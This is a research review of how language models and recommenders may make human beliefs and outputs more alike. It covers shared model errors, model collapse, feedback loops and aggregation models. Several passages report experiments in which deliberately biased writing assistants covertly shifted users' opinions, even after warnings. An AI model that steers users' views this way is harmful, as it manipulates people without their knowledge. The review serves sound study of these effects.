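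The right baseline depends on the purpose. Researchers testing whether common training makes models alike have to adjust for how hard the questions are. A person asking three models for advice doesn't need that adjustment, because if all three are wrong, it makes no difference to her whether the question was hard or the models had learned the same falsehood.

Hossain and colleagues avoided the circularity by estimating difficulty from the small models' answers. Controlling for difficulty left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged on one dataset and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This does not rule out difficulty as an explanation, because different questions may be hard for small and large models.

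The cause of the shared errors is also unsettled. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, studied preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In one family of open models, it raised the correlation between repeated runs of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Hossain and colleagues, most of whose comparisons were between different models, tried another tuning method and saw the correlation fall slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The findings may be compatible, since tuning could make each model more consistent with itself without making different models more alike.

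### Suggestions that change opinions

Shared errors matter to a group only if its members adopt them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 participants to test how far a model can shift its users' attitudes. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

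In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could accept them by pressing tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour standardized tests. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but got no suggestions.

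Afterwards, people who had seen suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who had written unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who had not accepted any suggestions. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions does not explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned to one side, and their opinions moved toward that side. The opinions of people who wrote unaided did not move. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it immediately afterwards reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape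 views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who got suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

The assistants in both experiments were deliberately biased, so the results show that a writing assistant can influence opinions, but not that ordinary assistants make people more alike. The researchers also measured only short-term effects. An earlier experiment by Jakesch, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, with more than 1,500 people has the same limitation because its assistant was also deliberately biased. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose assistant was biased for or against social media were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

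Direct advice also sometimes changes people's answers. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased algorithm. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

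If everyone used the same biased assistant, their opinions could become correlated without becoming more similar. If a million people all move half a point in the same direction, they may differ from each other as much as before, but their average also moves half a point. Averaging over more people who use the assistant will not correct that shift.

### Whether users become more alike

Much of the evidence for convergence concerns text. In an experiment published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that using AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to each other. Sourati and colleagues later found that writing styles had generally become less varied across social media, news and scientific text since the release of ChatGPT. In a 2026 opinion paper, Sourati and co-authors argued that language models homogenize thought as well as expression.

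Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, objects that people can express different ideas in similar words. Ideas and wording are easier to separate in computer code, so Burtch analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, where contestants build prediction models for the same task. One measure of similarity compared the literal code, such as variable names. The other used an AI system that represents code by what it does, so programs that used the same method counted as similar even when their wording differed.

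After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, contestants' literal code became more similar, but the similarity of their approaches showed no significant change. They converged most on routine matters such as naming variables and loading data, and not on their choice of machine-learning algorithm. The clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a seed used 42, more than twice the share at ChatGPT's release.

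The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is stronger for the number of independent ways in which they varied than for the average distance between two programs' approaches. The margin of error excludes a decline as large as the one in literal code for the first measure, but not for the second. Burtch also estimated how much of each contest's code came from AI. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, the distance between programs was 0.017 lower for literal code and 0.009 lower for approaches. The second figure is small but statistically significant, so approaches may have become somewhat less diverse.

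Burtch suggests that people converge on whatever they leave to the model. A Kaggle contestant may specify an algorithm but leave the random seed to the model. Someone who only wants a bug fixed leaves the method to the model as well. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals have missed. A person who asks a chatbot what to think about an unfamiliar subject leaves much more to the model and has no such incentive, so the Kaggle result may not carry over to advice.

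Spiro looked for convergence in beliefs using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved toward those of the language models, but also toward the truth. After Spiro controlled for the movement toward the truth, the community had moved only about 0.2 percentage points toward the models for every 10 points between their forecasts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

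That result is weak evidence against influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a test of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. The test also covers early use at most, because the second forecast came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, and Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025 from models that did not exist when the second forecast was made. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since their collective forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

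In the same data, even before ChatGPT, the community tended to overestimate the same categories of events as the models did. The correlation was 0.87, but it rests on only five categories and narrowly misses statistical significance. Spiro infers that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a person who checks a belief with a model may hear her own mistake repeated and take it for independent confirmation.

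### When a model edits what people tell each other

A model can also shift the opinions people express when it helps them write to each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Every model shifted the opinions expressed on some topics, and the shifts were largely similar across models from different developers. Unlike the models in the autocomplete experiments, these had not been told to take a side.

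A platform's instructions to a model can also bias what it writes. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature of the social network X in which the Grok model explains a post, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported a post's stance more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

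To find out what such tilts could do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI editor to a standard model of opinion change. Each person *i* has an initial opinion *x*ᵢ(0) between 0 and 1 and updates it in rounds:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here λ is the weight people place on their own initial opinion, and *W*ᵢⱼ is person *j*'s share of the influence on person *i*. The editor turns an opinion *x* into *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν. It pulls every post toward its neutral point ν, the only opinion it leaves unchanged, and the pull is stronger when *m* is smaller.

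In an invented example, everyone starts at 0.5 and would stay there without the editor. Let λ be 0.2, *m* be 0.9 and ν be 0.8. When a person at 0.5 writes a post, the editor changes it to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03. Readers combine this with their initial opinion and move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. The editor also raises their next posts, which start from 0.524, and opinions reach 0.541 in the second round and 0.554 in the third. They settle at 0.586, where the pull of people's initial opinions balances the pull of the editor. The total shift is 0.086, almost three times the 0.03 shift from a single edit.

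If everyone has the same λ and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in the average opinion equals the shift from one round of edits times (1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)). This factor is 0.8/0.28, or 2.86, in the example, but it falls below one if people are stubborn enough. With λ at 0.6, the same editor would move the average opinion by 0.019, less than one round of edits does.

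This too can shift everyone's opinions in the same direction without making them converge. If everyone hears everyone else equally, the rule implies that the editor moves all opinions by the same amount, so the gaps between people are the same as they would have been without the editor.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using tilts they measured in Gemma 3. When 60% of users let the model edit their posts, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The network and the edits were real, but the researchers chose the users' stubbornness and starting opinions. The simulated readers also took every post at face value. Readers who recognised the editor's tilt and allowed for it would change their opinions less, although warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, which suggests that knowing about a bias may not be enough.

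## Recommenders and language models that learn from what they influenced

The AI editor in Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulation shifts people's opinions but never learns from them. The developers of many real systems, however, train each new version on choices or writing that the previous version influenced. Unless they keep track of what the previous version contributed, its influence counts as new evidence in training.

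Suppose 1,000 listeners like two songs equally, but 60% of them play whichever song their app lists first. The app lists song A first, so it records 600 plays for A and 400 for B. If plays reflected only taste, that gap would be very strong evidence that listeners prefer A. A new version trained on these records still lists A first and records another 600 plays for it from the next 1,000 listeners. The evidence for A seems to have doubled, although nobody has learned anything more about which song listeners prefer. The app could expose the mistake by listing B first for a random half of its listeners, since each song would then get about 500 plays.

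### Recommenders trained on their own recommendations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 users. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user picked one item based on her own taste and the item's rank in her list. One recommender ranked items by overall popularity. Other recommenders matched items' attributes to users' tastes, used the choices of a user's social contacts, or inferred hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. For comparison, some users got random lists, and others got ideal lists ranked by each item's true value to them.

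To measure similarity, the researchers paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen, and compared the result with the same pair's similarity under ideal lists. When a recommender trained on users' choices only once, users became slightly too similar for a while and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step, users became more alike than their tastes justified, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in the value they got from their choices. This happened with every recommender except the random one. Users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'.

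The simulation's design may partly explain the missing benefit. The simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them, so a recommender could add little to their knowledge. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) also objects that the pairs of users being compared change each time the recommender retrains, because its estimates of which users are similar change. When users are paired by their true tastes instead, not every recommender makes them more alike than the ideal one does. But Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, which avoids this problem, and still found excess similarity, which was greatest with the popularity ranking.

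Personalization can instead separate groups. A popularity ranking steers everyone toward the same items, but a recommender that relies on social contacts or inferred tastes steers each user toward the choices of people it matches her with. Jazz fans may become more alike, as may metal fans, while the two groups' tastes diverge. Chaney and colleagues suggest that majority dominance and echo chambers may both result from relying too heavily on what a recommender has already learned about its users. In their simulation, though, users became more alike across the whole population as well as among similar users.

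Simulated users have fixed tastes, so these results concern what people choose, not what they think. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a feed's effect on attitudes in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers used the social network X for ten days with a browser extension that reordered their feeds. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and moved them up or down. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel a little over two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had about the opposite effect. The experiment did not include retraining X's recommender on the altered feeds, so it covers only the step from feed to attitudes.

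### Model collapse

Language models enter the same kind of loop when developers train them on web text that earlier models wrote, or that people wrote with a model's help. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when this continues for several generations. The models lose rare content and then accuracy, a process called *model collapse*.

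They identified three sources of error that accumulate. The main one is sampling. A finite dataset leaves some things out by chance, and a model trained on it cannot pass those things on. The second is the limited range of patterns a model can represent. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two peaks, however much data there is. The third is the training procedure, which may fail to find the best model among those it could produce.

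Rare content disappears first because a sample is most likely to miss it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how long a word survives if each generation learns only the word frequencies in a sample from the previous one. Once a word is missing from a sample, it cannot reappear in later generations. By the paper's formula, a word that occurs once in the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with about 97% for a word that occurs 20 times.

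Variety can shrink even when nothing disappears outright. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution with variance 1, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from that one, and repeat. Each fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each new variance is on average 99% of the previous one. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

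Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. But the variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 0.36 after 100 generations, because a few runs with large variances raise the average. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction the variance eventually goes to zero. Suresh and colleagues found that the collapse takes a number of generations roughly proportional to the sample size, so a model that learns almost perfectly from a huge dataset would lose little in each generation.

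Real language models do not learn perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, by training it further on Wikipedia text. They had it continue passages from that text, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this. They measured each generation's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With no original data after the first generation, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later models produced more of the text that was most likely under the first model, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced.

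### Keeping the original data

In the harsher of these two tests, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In practice, old web pages mostly remain available when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation trains on the original data and the output of every earlier model.

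They proved that accumulating data keeps the error bounded in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy outcomes. If each generation's data replace the last, the squared error after *n* generations is *n* times that of a model fitted once to real data. If the data accumulate, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times as large, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times as large with replacement and 1.55 times as large with accumulation. The *i*th dataset makes up 1/*i* of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model 1/*i* as much as it would if the model were fitted to that dataset alone, and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error.

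In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, replacing the training data with the previous model's output made each generation worse, while adding that output to the existing data kept error level or reduced it. Adding data also gives later models more to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic. The models still got worse, though more slowly. With a model that generates images of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

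Even when error stays bounded, it can be higher than with human data alone, by up to 64% in the regression case. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which even a small share of synthetic data made models worse. That is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, since synthetic data can do some harm without the harm growing without limit.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested mixtures of fresh human text and the previous model's output. One set of models predicted each word from the two before it, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Another used OPT-125m and Wikipedia text. "Rare words" are those outside the 1,000 most common.

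| Fresh human text in each generation | Rare words left, simple model (12 generations) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 generations) | Perplexity, OPT-125m (47 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 49% | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 86% | 89% | 52 |

The decline levelled off in every mixture, but at a lower level when there was less fresh text. For the simple model, chance sampling alone predicted the final share of surviving rare words to within one percentage point. When it got no fresh text, OPT-125m kept more rare words than sampling predicted, probably because every generation started again from Meta's original model, which supplied rare words from outside the loop.

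Filtering synthetic text can make the loss of rare words worse. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. The model assigns low probability to sentences with rare words, so a filter for plausible text tends to remove them. In the simple model, a filter that favoured rare words saved more of them but also kept more errors, and perplexity rose faster.

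A filter can help if it brings in information from outside the loop, for example by checking answers against the facts. Le cites Drayson and colleagues (2025), who prevented collapse by selecting text with a detector of machine writing, and Yi and colleagues (2026), who found that checking can improve a model only up to the level of the checker. Le did not test such filters. The largest model in these experiments had 125 million parameters, so they are better evidence of how the loss works than of how large it would be in a leading model today.

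Even perfect copying leaves a model out of date when the facts change. Le also trained OPT-125m on statements about where 2,000 invented people lived, and moved some of the people between generations. When 30% of the training text was fresh and 40% of the people moved each time, the model named an outdated city for 8% of them. The figure was 21% when each generation continued from the previous model instead of starting again from Meta's original model. Models trained only on fresh text gave outdated answers for at most 3%.

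### An AI that averages people's beliefs

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the loop runs through people's beliefs. Each person starts with one private signal about an unknown number and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people she listens to. An *AI aggregator* averages the population's beliefs and feeds the result back to it. Person *i*'s belief at time *t* is *p*ᵢ(*t*), and the AI's output is *a*(*t*). After the first round, they change as follows:

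*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ*p*ᵢ(*t*)

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ(*t*) + βᵢ*a*(*t*)

The training weight αᵢ is person *i*'s share of the AI's training data, and βᵢ is how much she relies on the AI. *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight she gives person *j* when listening to other people. The AI updates more slowly when ρ is higher. In the first round, people average each other's initial beliefs without the AI, while the AI forms its first answer from those same beliefs.

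Everyone eventually agrees, and the *learning gap* is the distance between their consensus and the plain average of all the private signals. That average is the best estimate available because the signals are equally good. The AI improves learning if it narrows the gap.

In one example, two people trust each other and themselves equally. Their signals are 100 and 0, their training weights are 0.8 and 0.2, both rely on the AI with weight 0.3, and ρ is 0.5. Without the AI, they would agree on 50 after one round, and the learning gap would be zero. With the AI, both people are still at 50 after the first round, but the AI is at 80. In the next round, the people move to 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59, and the AI moves to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. All three eventually converge to 61.25. The first person's influence on the outcome has risen from 50% to about 61%, the second person's has fallen to about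 39%, and the learning gap is 11.25.

These two people had nothing to gain from the AI because they already pooled their evidence perfectly. An AI can help when some people in a population have too much influence, because its training can give the others more weight. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues studied a majority and a minority group, each of which listens mostly to its own members. They asked whether any one choice of training weights improves learning across a range of segregation levels and at every level of reliance on the AI, because a developer is unlikely to know either level exactly.

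If the AI updates slowly enough, with ρ above some threshold, a range of training weights passes this test. Below the threshold, essentially none do. An AI that updates quickly follows current beliefs closely, and those already reflect the majority's excess influence and the AI's own earlier answers. Slow updating weakens that feedback. The proof assumes that the range of segregation levels includes strong segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within a group must be more than 4 times as likely as links between groups at the low end of that range, and more than 40 times as likely at the high end. The theorem doesn't rule out that fast updating helps in a particular population that the developer understands well.

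If everyone relies on the AI equally and only a little, giving the minority more weight in training improves learning when segregation is moderate. It overcorrects when segregation is low, and when segregation is high, the groups hear too little from each other to correct the AI. Giving the majority too much weight always does harm. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, too much means more than 80% of the training weight.

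Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compared one global aggregator with two local ones. This version has two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one. Each local aggregator covers one topic and learns only from the group informed about it, which also relies on that aggregator more than the other group does. Local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic, because a single set of training weights cannot favour the informed group on both.

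Some of this advantage follows from the assumptions. Uninformed people start with a belief of zero, and others average it in as if it were evidence, so a system that ignores them has an advantage from the beginning. The global aggregator must also use the same weights for every topic, whereas a real language model might learn to rely on doctors about medicine and on farmers about crops.

### When people stop finding things out

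People in the aggregator model get all their evidence at the start. In reality, people have to keep gathering evidence, and they may gather less if they can ask an AI. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If an AI gives her the answer, she has less reason to make that effort, and so she adds less to general knowledge. In the model, general knowledge can eventually vanish if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves and the AI's advice is more accurate than some threshold. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. Better ways of sharing discoveries always help in the model and make collapse less likely.

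Le's model gives a less extreme result. People can find out a fact for themselves at a cost, or ask a language model that trains on what people write. If a right answer is worth 1 and finding out costs 0.3, people who find out gain 0.7. As long as the language model is right more than 70% of the time, people gain more by asking, so more of them ask, less new information reaches the next language model, and its accuracy falls. If accuracy drops below 70%, people start finding things out again. Accuracy settles at 70%, and people are no better off than they were without the language model.

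That result assumes that finding out costs everyone the same. When Le let costs vary between 0 and 0.6, the average gain was 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it, and those with the highest costs benefited most. Letting people check an answer at a cost of 0.05, and find out the truth when it is wrong, raises the average gain to 0.93 even with equal costs.

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model people who work in pairs, where the quality of AI work falls as more people use AI. In this model, AI always makes people worse off on average if they would have done the task without it and if quality drops fast enough that some of them keep working by hand.

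In one of their examples, a person's own work takes 2 units of effort and is worth 2.25 to her and 2.25 to her partner. Without AI, everyone works, and each person gains 2.5 from both partners' work after subtracting her own effort. AI work takes only 1.5 units of effort, so people switch to it until half of them use it and its value to each partner has fallen to 1.75. Compared with doing the work herself, an AI user then saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in value, so she is no better off. But her partner also loses 0.5, so the average gain falls to 2.25. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises welfare in the model. The model assumes that AI work is never better than human work and that heavier use always lowers its quality, but retained human data and good filters might prevent that decline.

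The evidence that people are contributing less knowledge is limited. The main example in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) is Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, or spent the time they saved on harder problems whose solutions they later shared. Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not estimate how strongly people cut their effort when AI improves, although their prediction of collapse depends on it.
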